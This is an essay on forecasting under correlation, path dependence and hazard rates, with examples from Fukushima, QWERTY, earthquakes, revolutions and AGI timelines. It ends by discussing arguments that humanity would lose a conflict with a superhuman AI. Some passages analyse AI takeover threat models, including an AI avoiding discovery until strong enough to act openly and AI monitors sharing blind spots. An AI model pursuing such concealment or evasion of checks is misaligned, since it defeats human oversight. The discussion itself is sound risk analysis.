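The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. The three generators cooled by air instead of seawater were undamaged, but water had reached the switchgear that distributed power from two of them, so only one could still supply power. Three reactors melted down. If 12 generators each failed independently one time in 100, they would all fail together one time in 10²⁴.

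The standard way of allowing for this is the *β-factor model*, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components together. If each of n components fails with probability q, the chance of losing all of them is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

If q is 1% and β is 5%, two generators fail together about 5.9 times in 10,000, and adding a third reduces this only to 5.0. If the failures were independent, the third generator would reduce the risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

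The model can also overestimate the chance of joint failure, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, according to a study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A shared cause doesn't always disable everything, as the generator that kept working at Fukushima shows. So a forecaster who finds a link between two routes shouldn't assume they always fail together.

### What the routes have in common

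The Idaho National Laboratory sorts common-cause failures by their cause and by their *coupling factor*, the shared feature that exposes several components to that cause. Components may share a design, a maintenance crew or a basement that can flood. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in its guidance that components from different manufacturers may still share a design.

We can test whether routes to victory are independent by supposing that one has failed and asking whether the reason would also stop the others. A burglar might get in through the front door, the back door or a window. These routes are independent if the only obstacle is a lock on each, but much less so if one alarm covers the whole house, if he needs the same van for all of them, or if he may decide not to go.

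Plans by which an AI might defeat humanity can also share requirements. The AI needs hardware to run on and a goal that brings it into conflict with people, and it may have to avoid discovery until it is strong enough to act openly. If each of these three requirements independently had an 80% chance of being met, the chance that any plan succeeds could not exceed about 51%, however many plans there were. If each had a 99% chance, the limit would be about 97%. A shared requirement therefore weakens a disjunctive argument only to the extent that the requirement might not be met.

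In his review of Carlsmith, Soares says that a decisive advantage very likely depends on the quality of an AI's thinking. If so, many routes would become available together once an AI's thinking was good enough, and most would be unavailable to an AI that fell short. Carlsmith replied that the stories he had tried to construct often relied on a few advanced technologies and were harder to tell without them. Soares thought there were several sufficient routes. Neither estimated how strongly the routes were correlated, which we would need to know to use the formula.

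Countermeasures can also link routes, because blocking one can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to the strongest models guards against some dangers but may worsen others, such as the concentration of power.

### Barriers that an attack must pass

Independence can help the defender too. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each of five independent barriers has a 3% chance of getting past all five.

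Both calculations apply when there are several routes with barriers on each. If an attacker has ten independent routes, and each has three barriers that he passes half the time, a given route succeeds 12.5% of the time and at least one succeeds 74% of the time. If a single barrier shared by all the routes replaces one barrier on each, every route is as hard as before, but the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 47%, because if he fails at the shared barrier, trying another route doesn't help. A defender with limited resources should therefore look for something that all the routes need.

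Several barriers can also fail for the same reason. Two programs that check an AI's work may miss the same trick if they were trained on similar data, and the second check then adds little. The cyclic attack, for example, beat more than one Go program.

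## Path dependence and increasing returns

Drivers in a country need to keep to the same side of the road, and either side will do. It was therefore easy to predict that each country would settle on one side, but not which, and countries still differ. Every driver who keeps left makes it safer for others to do the same, so a small early majority tends to grow. Economists call this *increasing returns*, a process in which being ahead raises the chance of getting further ahead. It can lead to *path dependence*, in which early chance events have a lasting effect on the final outcome.

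In our earlier calculations about contests, the leader got no such help. A side with a 55% chance of winning a point had that same chance whether it was ahead or behind, so later points soon outweighed early luck.

### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of increasing returns is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), the mathematician George Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

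The first draw is red half the time. The urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks also have a chance of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, any particular sequence of k red and n − k black draws has probability

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

regardless of the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k reds in n draws is 1/(n + 1). Every total from 0 to n is equally likely.

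In each run of the urn, the share of red approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Before the first draw, a forecaster can be sure that the share will settle but has no idea where. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that red holds the majority in the long run rises from 50% to 75%.

Since the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability, they look exactly like tosses of a biased coin whose bias somebody picked at random beforehand. If 80% of the draws in a long record are red, we can't tell from the record whether red had an advantage from the start or was just lucky early on. Anyone who infers a skill gap from past results has the same problem, because a long winning record is good evidence of skill only if earlier wins didn't cause later ones.

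### Stronger and weaker reinforcement

Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* describes a family of processes in which a colour that has n balls receives the next one with probability proportional to n^p. Pólya's urn is the case p = 1. Suppose red has 200 balls and black has 100, so red's share is 67%. Red's chance of getting the next ball is 59% when p = 1/2, 67% when p = 1, and 80% when p = 2. If p is below 1, the leader's share therefore tends to fall, and both shares approach a half. If p is above 1, the leader's share tends to rise, and eventually one colour receives every new ball.

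Herman Rubin found a way to prove this. Suppose p = 2 and the two colours receive balls independently. When a colour has n balls, the wait for its next one is random, with an exponential distribution and an average of 1/n² minutes. The next ball to arrive is then red with probability r²/(r² + b²), where r and b are the numbers of red and black balls, just as in the urn. A colour's average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 minutes, so it would receive infinitely many balls in a finite time. One colour does so while the other still has a finite number, and in the urn the slower colour never receives another ball. When p = 1, the average waits are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which add up to infinity, so both colours keep receiving balls.

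If p = 2 and each of the two colours starts with one ball, there is a 54% chance that every draw will be the same colour as the first. A forecaster can be certain that one colour will take over, but can only guess which.

Weaker feedback can take a very long time to produce a winner. Oliveira shows that the chance of the two colours still being close after n balls shrinks in proportion to n^(1−p). If p is 1.1, multiplying the number of balls by a thousand only halves that chance. But a clear lead is hard to lose. If one colour has 52% of a very large number of balls, its share will almost certainly never fall to 51%.

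A simple test works for most urns that gain one ball at a time. Let f(x) be the chance that the next ball is red when red's share is x. The share tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and to fall where f(x) is smaller. In Pólya's urn f(x) = x everywhere, so nothing pushes the share in either direction and it can settle anywhere. Now suppose somebody draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and adds one ball of the majority colour. Then

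f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

When red's share is 60%, the next ball is red with probability 64.8%, so the share tends to rise, whereas at 40% it tends to fall. The share ends at 0 or 1, and the boundary between their basins of attraction is a half.

A process can be certain to approach an outcome, but so slowly that the prediction is of no use. In Bernard Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colours, in different numbers. Suppose it adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. The share of each colour still approaches a half, which Pemantle remarks many people find counterintuitive. But halving the distance from a half takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws, so for any practical purpose the early draws decide the result.

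### When one colour has an advantage

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and drawing a red ball adds two more red balls while drawing a black ball adds only one more black ball. In the long run, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the square of the number of black balls. Black's share therefore shrinks to zero however many black balls are drawn early on, although black balls are still drawn occasionally. In this urn, we can predict both that one color will dominate and which one.

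An advantage is less reliable when the feedback is stronger. If red is made twice as attractive in the earlier urn with p = 2, the next ball is red with probability 2r²/(2r² + b²). When each colour starts with one ball, red takes over about 80% of the time and black the other 20%. When each starts with ten balls, red takes over more than 99% of the time, because black would need a much longer run of luck to get far enough ahead.

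### Arthur's competing technologies

Economists knew about increasing returns long before they could model them. As W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute recounts, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", which could be any of them. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur treated market growth as a random process in which each technology improves as more people adopt it.

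The basic model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of people, who arrive one at a time in random order. Each person adopts the technology worth more to them, which depends on how much they like it and how many people already use it. Suppose A's fans value A at 10 and B at 6, B's fans do the reverse, and every existing user adds 1 to a technology's value. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives. If A gets five users ahead, B's fans choose A as well, since 6 + 5 is more than 10. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

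In general, someone who values her favourite at g more than the alternative will abandon it when it falls more than g/r users behind, where r is the value each user adds. Arthur calls the result *lock-in*. It is an *absorbing state*, one that is never left once entered. In the example, lock-in happens after 25 adopters on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win. If existing users added no value, everyone would stick with their favourite and each technology's share would approach a half.

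Lock-in is also expensive to undo. A subsidy worth slightly more than 4 per person would win A's fans over to B when the two technologies have the same number of users, but once A is 100 users ahead, even B's own fans would need more than 96. Arthur adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely. If people think A will win, they have a reason to choose it before it is ahead.

Now suppose B's fans value A at 8 instead of 6. They will switch when A is three users ahead, while B still needs a lead of five to win over A's fans. The formula for a contest without a skill gap gives A a 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5%, chance of winning. People would be better off on average if everyone used A, but B locks in more than a third of the time.

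In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) concluded that under increasing returns, knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict market shares. In Smith's classroom auctions, by contrast, the price could be predicted from the limits written on the students' cards.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes designed it for a typewriter that Remington began producing in late 1873. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival layout in 1936 and claimed that it was faster, less tiring and easier to learn. David (1985) made the case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that QWERTY had become locked in even though Dvorak's layout was arguably better.

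Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, describes the three forces in David's account. Typists' skills had to match the keyboards in offices, training was cheaper if everyone learned the same layout, and skilled typists found it hard to switch. David thought early accidents could have great influence in such a market.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They repeated their case in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason, a magazine that favours free markets. The article describes four studies of retraining.

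| Study | Typists who switched to Dvorak | Typists who stayed with QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours | 18 typists improved by 28% from 29 words a minute |
| General Services Administration, 1950s | 10 typists needed over 100 hours to regain their old speed | 10 matched typists then improved faster than the Dvorak group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | Six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours | None |
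| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists reached up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours | None |

The Navy study's results strongly favored Dvorak, but it measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the QWERTY group's average over the first four tests with its average over the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut QWERTY's measured improvement by almost half. They also cite Earle Strong's report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the Navy experiment himself. Strong ran a separate study for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. Dvorak's supporters accuse the two economists of leaving out facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

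The two later studies are small and have no comparison group, but they don't depend on either man. They suggest that any advantage is a few per cent at most, and typists might have gained as much from extra practice on QWERTY. If a typist loses 100 hours to retraining and then types 3% faster, she needs about 3,300 hours of typing to make up the loss. Staying with QWERTY could therefore be sensible for her even if Dvorak would have been slightly better for a beginner.

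Evidence from early typing contests also counts against the idea that QWERTY won by pure luck. In a popular account, it won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist of his day, happened to use a Remington when he won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests. A week later in New York, McGurrin narrowly beat May Orr, 95.8 words a minute to 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

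Kay argues that QWERTY won on technical merit. Each key on an early Remington moved a metal typebar, and neighbouring typebars tended to jam if someone typed their letters in quick succession. Kay counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would risk a jam. With QWERTY, the risk arose about once every 860 words, compared with every 14 words for an alphabetical keyboard and every 27 for Dvorak's layout.

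If Kay is right, an engineer in 1873 might have had good reason to bet on QWERTY over an alphabetical keyboard. But modern keyboards have no typebars, so the layout has outlasted the problem it solved. Its survival is a kind of path dependence, whether or not QWERTY is inferior. Few computer users switch to Dvorak, although reprogramming a keyboard costs almost nothing, and Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak offers too little. David could answer that users would still have to retrain.

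### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun the typewriter market to see whether another keyboard would win. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) made this kind of comparison possible by creating several copies of a music market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

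Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used each song's popularity in this independent group as a measure of its quality. They randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where people could see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In one experiment the researchers arranged the songs at random, and in a second they listed the most downloaded songs first, which made popularity harder to miss.

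In both experiments, success was more unequal and less predictable in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. This difference was larger than that between random halves of the independent group, and larger still when the most popular songs came first. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar participants, knowing more about either could not have removed this uncertainty.

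Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone could therefore have predicted that each world would have a few hits, and could have ruled out the worst songs, without knowing which of the good songs would come first. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to pick hits for this reason, not because they are bad judges of music.

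Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 people from a very different population and got similar results. In another experiment, published in 2008, they reversed the popularity ranking and showed the false figures to new participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular did become more popular, but the very best songs eventually recovered. All these experiments used unknown bands and participants who could not talk to one another. The researchers expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews also affect what people choose.

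### Recognising increasing returns

A forecaster can start by comparing growth rates. In Pólya's urn, both colours grow by the same percentage on average. If the leader grows by a larger percentage than its rivals, one competitor may be taking over. A better product would also grow faster, though, so the comparison can't separate feedback from quality. The false download figures could separate the two, because they changed a song's apparent lead without changing the song.

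Outside the laboratory, the best substitute for an experiment is to compare similar markets or countries that started separately. If they settled on different outcomes for no obvious reason, as countries did when choosing which side of the road to drive on, there are probably several stable outcomes. If they all settled on the same one, its quality or their shared circumstances may have mattered more than early luck. A single case is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, which is also a problem in studying contingency in evolution.

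The size of the early totals matters too, because one chance event can change a small total much more than a large one. In Pólya's urn, red has a 75% chance of keeping its majority in the long run if six of the first ten balls are red, and a 98% chance if 60 of the first 100 are. Waiting therefore makes the winner easier to predict, but by then it may be too late to act on the forecast. This is one reason people worry about early leads among AI developers.

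A forecast of lock-in also assumes that nobody changes the rules or introduces something new. The colour that takes over an urn stays dominant forever because no third colour can enter. New products can enter real markets, and Reason points out that DOS displaced an earlier operating system, CP/M, before Windows displaced DOS.

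## Whether an event happens, when it happens and how

When DOS displaced CP/M, an observer could have guessed that something would one day displace DOS, without knowing what or when. Whether, when and how an event happens are separate forecasts, and someone can be right about one and badly wrong about the others.

The physicist Leo Szilard was the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Szilard also misjudged how a bomb would reach its target. The letter, which Albert Einstein signed, suggested that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft and might have to enter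 an enemy port by boat, but American bombers dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945.

### Hazard rates

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose an old wooden pier has a constant hazard rate λ of being lost to a storm. It survives a very short time dt with probability 1 − λdt. Multiplying these probabilities over T years gives e^(−λT), so the chance that a storm has destroyed it by then is

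1 − e^(−λT).

If λ is 2% a year, the chance that a storm has destroyed the pier is 18% after ten years, 63% after 50 and 98% after 200. We can be almost sure that the pier will not last two centuries, but we can say very little about when it will be destroyed. The median wait is 35 years, and there is a one in four chance that the storm comes within 14 years and the same chance that the pier is still standing after 69.

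Low hazard rates also make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% annual risk of a pandemic, so that one occurs every 50 years on average. Until one does, forecasters who said 2% have a worse record than those who said roughly zero. If one forecaster says 2% a year and another says 0.1%, twenty years without a pandemic should shift our odds towards the 0.1% forecaster by a factor of only 1.5, whereas a pandemic in the next year would shift them towards the 2% forecaster by a factor of 20.

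### Rival events

Now suppose that the council may demolish the pier before a storm gets to it, and that the hazard rate for this is 1% a year. Either event ends the matter. The pier disappears at a combined rate of 3% a year, so the median wait is ln 2/0.03, or about 23 years. Whatever year it disappears in, a storm is twice as likely as the council to be the cause. If λ₁ is the storm rate and λ₂ is the demolition rate, the chance that the storm comes first is

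λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01) = 2/3.

If both rates double, the median wait halves to less than 12 years, but the chance that the storm comes first is still 2/3. Whether the storm destroys the pier depends on the ratio of the two rates, while when the pier disappears depends on their sum. Someone who knows only that the storm's rate is twice the council's can therefore give the odds but can't estimate the date.

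This separation fails if the rates change differently over time. If a breakwater protects the pier from storms for the first 20 years, the council has an 18% chance of demolishing it in that period, and the chance that a storm eventually destroys it falls from 67% to 55%. A rate can also shrink so quickly that the event may never happen. Suppose there is no council, and better sea defences halve the storm rate every ten years. The storm rates for all future years then add up to about 0.29, so the chance that a storm ever destroys the pier is 1 − e^(−0.29), or about 25%.

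A deadline has a similar effect. Within 20 years, the storm has a 30% chance of destroying the pier, the council has a 15% chance of demolishing it, and there is a 55% chance that neither happens. Doubling both rates raises the storm's chance to 47%, so anyone forecasting whether the storm will destroy the pier by a given date has to know those rates.

The easiest mistake is to leave out a competing event. If the council might also rebuild the pier in concrete, at a rate of 3% a year, the chance that the storm comes first is only 1/3. A forecaster who considered only storms would have concluded that the pier was certain to be destroyed.

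### An earthquake 11 years late

Along the San Andreas fault in California, two plates of the earth's crust slide past each other by a few centimetres a year. Where the fault sticks, strain builds up until the rock slips, so another large earthquake is almost certain. The hazard rate should rise as the strain grows, which gave seismologists some hope of predicting dates.

Seismologists tried to predict the date of an earthquake at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had happened there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast another at around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. It came in September 2004. The rupture also travelled north-west along the fault, the opposite direction from the ruptures of 1934 and 1966. The seismologists were right that an earthquake of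 about this size would happen on this stretch of the fault, but six earlier cases were not enough to give a reliable date.

### "Sooner or later" forecasts that failed

A forecast that something will happen "sooner or later" has no deadline, but it can still fail if a rival event makes the outcome impossible or if the hazard rate falls to zero. For centuries, a doctor in any large European city could safely have predicted another smallpox outbreak. Vaccination then wiped out the disease, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

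Forecasts of catastrophe have a poor record. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions three that failed. Thomas Malthus, an English economist, argued in 1798 that population would keep outgrowing the food supply, but farmers now feed about eight times as many people. In the "Y2K" scare, people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years fixing the software, and people still argue about how much would have gone wrong without the fixes. Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

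Quirk also cites people who expected a nuclear war to destroy everything within a few decades. In his view, they were right about the danger but wrong about humanity's ability to avoid it. As a rough check, if the hazard rate since 1950 had been 10% a year, the chance of getting through 76 years without such a war would have been about one in 2,000. At 2% a year, it would have been 22%. The absence of a war is therefore strong evidence against the most alarmed forecasters, but it can't rule out a risk of 2% a year, which would still be alarming.

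Shariatmadari accepts that someone who keeps predicting disaster can still be right. A missed date should lower our trust in a forecaster's timing. How much it should lower our confidence that the event will happen depends on whether the forecaster's reasons for expecting it also implied the date.

### Revolutions

Geologists can measure the strain along a fault, but the economist Timur Kuran thinks the political equivalent of that strain is hidden, which is why revolutions surprise people. Kuran (1989) cites France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. Neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall, and his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was organising the opposition from exile.

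Kuran's explanation is that people living under repression hide their opinions, so nobody knows how many others would join a protest. Suppose ten people hate their government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to someone who needs to see nine. All ten end up protesting. Now suppose the second person needs to see two protesters instead of one. Then nobody joins the first protester. The two groups would look almost the same in an opinion poll, even if everyone answered honestly.

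After a revolution people talk openly about grievances they used to hide, and the old government looks as though it was bound to fall. A scholar quoted in The New York Review of Books said of 1989 that "no one foresaw this, but everyone could explain it afterward". That autumn the historian Arno Mayer assured his graduate students that, whatever else happened, Germany would not reunify, as one of them recalls on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2016). It reunified the following October. Events could also have turned violent. On 9 October 1989 the East German authorities assembled 8,000 men in Leipzig and told hospitals to prepare beds for casualties.

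In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) confidently forecast that revolutionary surprises will keep happening. In a 2011 Project Syndicate article, *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, he wrote that the danger exists wherever repression stops people from expressing their political preferences. Suppose there are 50 such governments, and each independently has a 1% chance a year of falling to a revolution. The probability that at least one will fall within ten years is about 99%, although nobody can say in advance which one. Real revolutions are less independent. The article appeared after protests had spread from Tunisia across the Arab world, and when revolutions come in waves, long quiet periods are more likely than under independence.

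### Why the detailed story sounds likelier

Predicting how something will happen means adding details, and each detail can only lower the probability. This is the *conjunction rule*:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A and B can't both happen without A happening, so the chance of both is never higher than the chance of A. If a storm has a 2/3 chance of destroying the pier, 60% of destructive storms come in winter, and half of those strike at night, then the chance that a storm destroys the pier on a winter night is only 20%.

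People often judge an event and a possible cause together to be more likely than the event alone. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely an event was in 1983, and another group how likely the same event was together with a possible cause. They had asked 245 Canadian students similar questions that April. The table gives geometric means from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). A geometric mean is a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers.

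| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

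The professionals who saw the longer statement gave it more than three times the probability that the other group gave the shorter one, although the longer one can't be more likely. Because each group saw only one of the two statements, nobody contradicted himself. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that people therefore also had no reason to take the shorter statement to mean "they suspend relations *without* an invasion".

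Tversky and Kahneman think that the added cause misleads people because they naturally ask how likely the effect would be *if* the cause occurred. A break in relations looks fairly likely if Russia invades Poland, which raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. In a test of this idea, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question asked about the age of one man and the heart attack of another, which removed the causal link, the figure fell to 29%.

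Stories can still show that an outcome is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle third of their book to a story in which an AI kills everyone, and in *Resources for Part II* they say it is not a prediction. Any one path is unlikely, as with Sotala's alternative scenarios, but they think many paths lead to the same end.

The details matter to anyone who wants to prevent the outcome. A sea wall, for example, protects the pier only against storms. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, argues that even slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for substantially different research and policies.

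### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard ones in much the same way. They consider it hard to call when dangerous AI will arrive and what method an AI would use in a conflict with humanity. They consider two predictions easy calls: that artificial minds will one day exceed human ones, and that humanity will not survive if it keeps building stronger AI.

Some dates are easy to predict, though. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the minute years ahead, but not whether clouds will hide it. A prediction is easier the less it depends on things the forecaster doesn't know, and the date of an eclipse depends little on such things.

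Quirk's list of the book's easy calls includes two that someone could have made years ago. A forecaster in 1975 could have said that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and one in 2006 could have said that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain proteins fold. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose these examples in 2025, when they knew how chess programs and protein prediction had turned out. As with revolutions, it is easy to see in hindsight what should have been obvious. A fairer test would be to write down a hundred easy calls in advance and count the failures. If "easy" means 99% likely, about one should fail.

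Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's easy calls is that if physics appears to allow something, someone will eventually do it. In terms of hazard rates, this assumes that people keep trying and that no competing event stops them for good. They are campaigning for such an event, an international agreement to stop AI development. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, so its claim doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to build it.

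Readers disagree about whether even the conditional claim is an easy call. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed ours and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less persuaded that it would choose to. A review in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven. It names three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals we intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

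### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, show how different the questions of whether and when can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record at predicting events. Its stricter definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

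The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The table compares the results with a constant hazard rate of 2.2% a year.

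| By | Experts' forecast × 80% | Constant 2.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 25% |
| 2050 | 40% | 41% |
| 2065 | 60% | 58% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80% |

The experts' dates are therefore close to those of someone who thinks AGI is about as likely to arrive in one year as in any other. I doubt many of the experts believe this. Combining forecasts from people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late can produce the same pattern.

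Forecasts on the website Metaculus have been less steady. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, its users' estimate for the first truly general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. In July 2026 the site's list of questions showed October 2032. The estimate moved 16 years earlier in the first two years and about one year earlier in the next three. If the hazard rate is constant, a median 28 years away implies a rate of 2.5% a year, and a median six years away implies about 11%. The implied rate has more than quadrupled, and this could have happened without users changing their minds about whether AGI will ever arrive.

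Some of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from definitions. Sempere reports that a colleague knows at least five ways to define human-level AGI for forecasting. Forecasters have also repeatedly expected nearer events to happen later than they did. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

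These misses are a reason to give earlier dates more weight, but they are little evidence about what would follow AGI. They also concern benchmarks, which can improve faster than the work they are meant to represent. Forecasts have often been too early as well, as Yudkowsky's was for nanotechnology.

### Scoring a claim that has no date

A guest on a Future of Life Institute podcast says a good prediction is, among other things, specific, well defined and unambiguous, so that people can later agree on whether it came true. The prediction "Superhuman AI would kill everyone" has no date, and if it came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it.

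Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have an interest in the dispute. They accept that nobody can yet produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also predict something about today's systems, and that Yudkowsky and Soares only explain new results after the fact. Sempere notes that debates in 2021 with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI did not lead to a string of large bets on short-term events.

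The best reply is to find earlier events to which the two sides assign different probabilities. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions that can eventually be settled. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million to disable an AI that has been seeking power, for example by acquiring resources or manipulating people.

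Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious warning event by 2030, and would put the risk at 24% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Her numbers are consistent, because

0.3 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.10.

In 2030 we can score her 30% forecast and hold her to whichever revised estimate then applies, 24% or 4%. McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question is by how much a forecaster expects its answer to change her estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. By this measure, their questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Only eight superforecasters did the rating, and they had to judge very small probabilities quickly.

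In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect for AI progress and for society if certain hypothetical developments occurred. Such conditional forecasts can be scored only if the condition is met.

Scoring well on intermediate events doesn't guarantee good judgement about the final one. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from lucky hits and obvious statements such as "there will be conflicts". In a later study, experts did better on things that change slowly. Their 25-year forecasts had an average squared error of 0.07, whereas always answering 50% would score 0.25.

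Warnings are also hard to score, because people may act on them. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster unless governments intervene, and governments then intervene, nobody can score the forecast.

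## Humanity against a superhuman AI: aims, sides and rules

In its simplest form, the argument that humanity would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI has three premises.

1. A superhuman AI steers towards some end.
2. Humanity stands in the way of that end.
3. When two sides have incompatible ends, the much more capable side gets its end.

Humanity therefore loses, although nobody can say which moves would defeat it. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the companion website to If Anyone Builds It that the smarter AIs are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". When Stockfish plays a human, everyone knows that Stockfish's goal is to win, that there are two players, and which moves are legal. In a conflict with an AI, a forecaster can't take any of this for granted.

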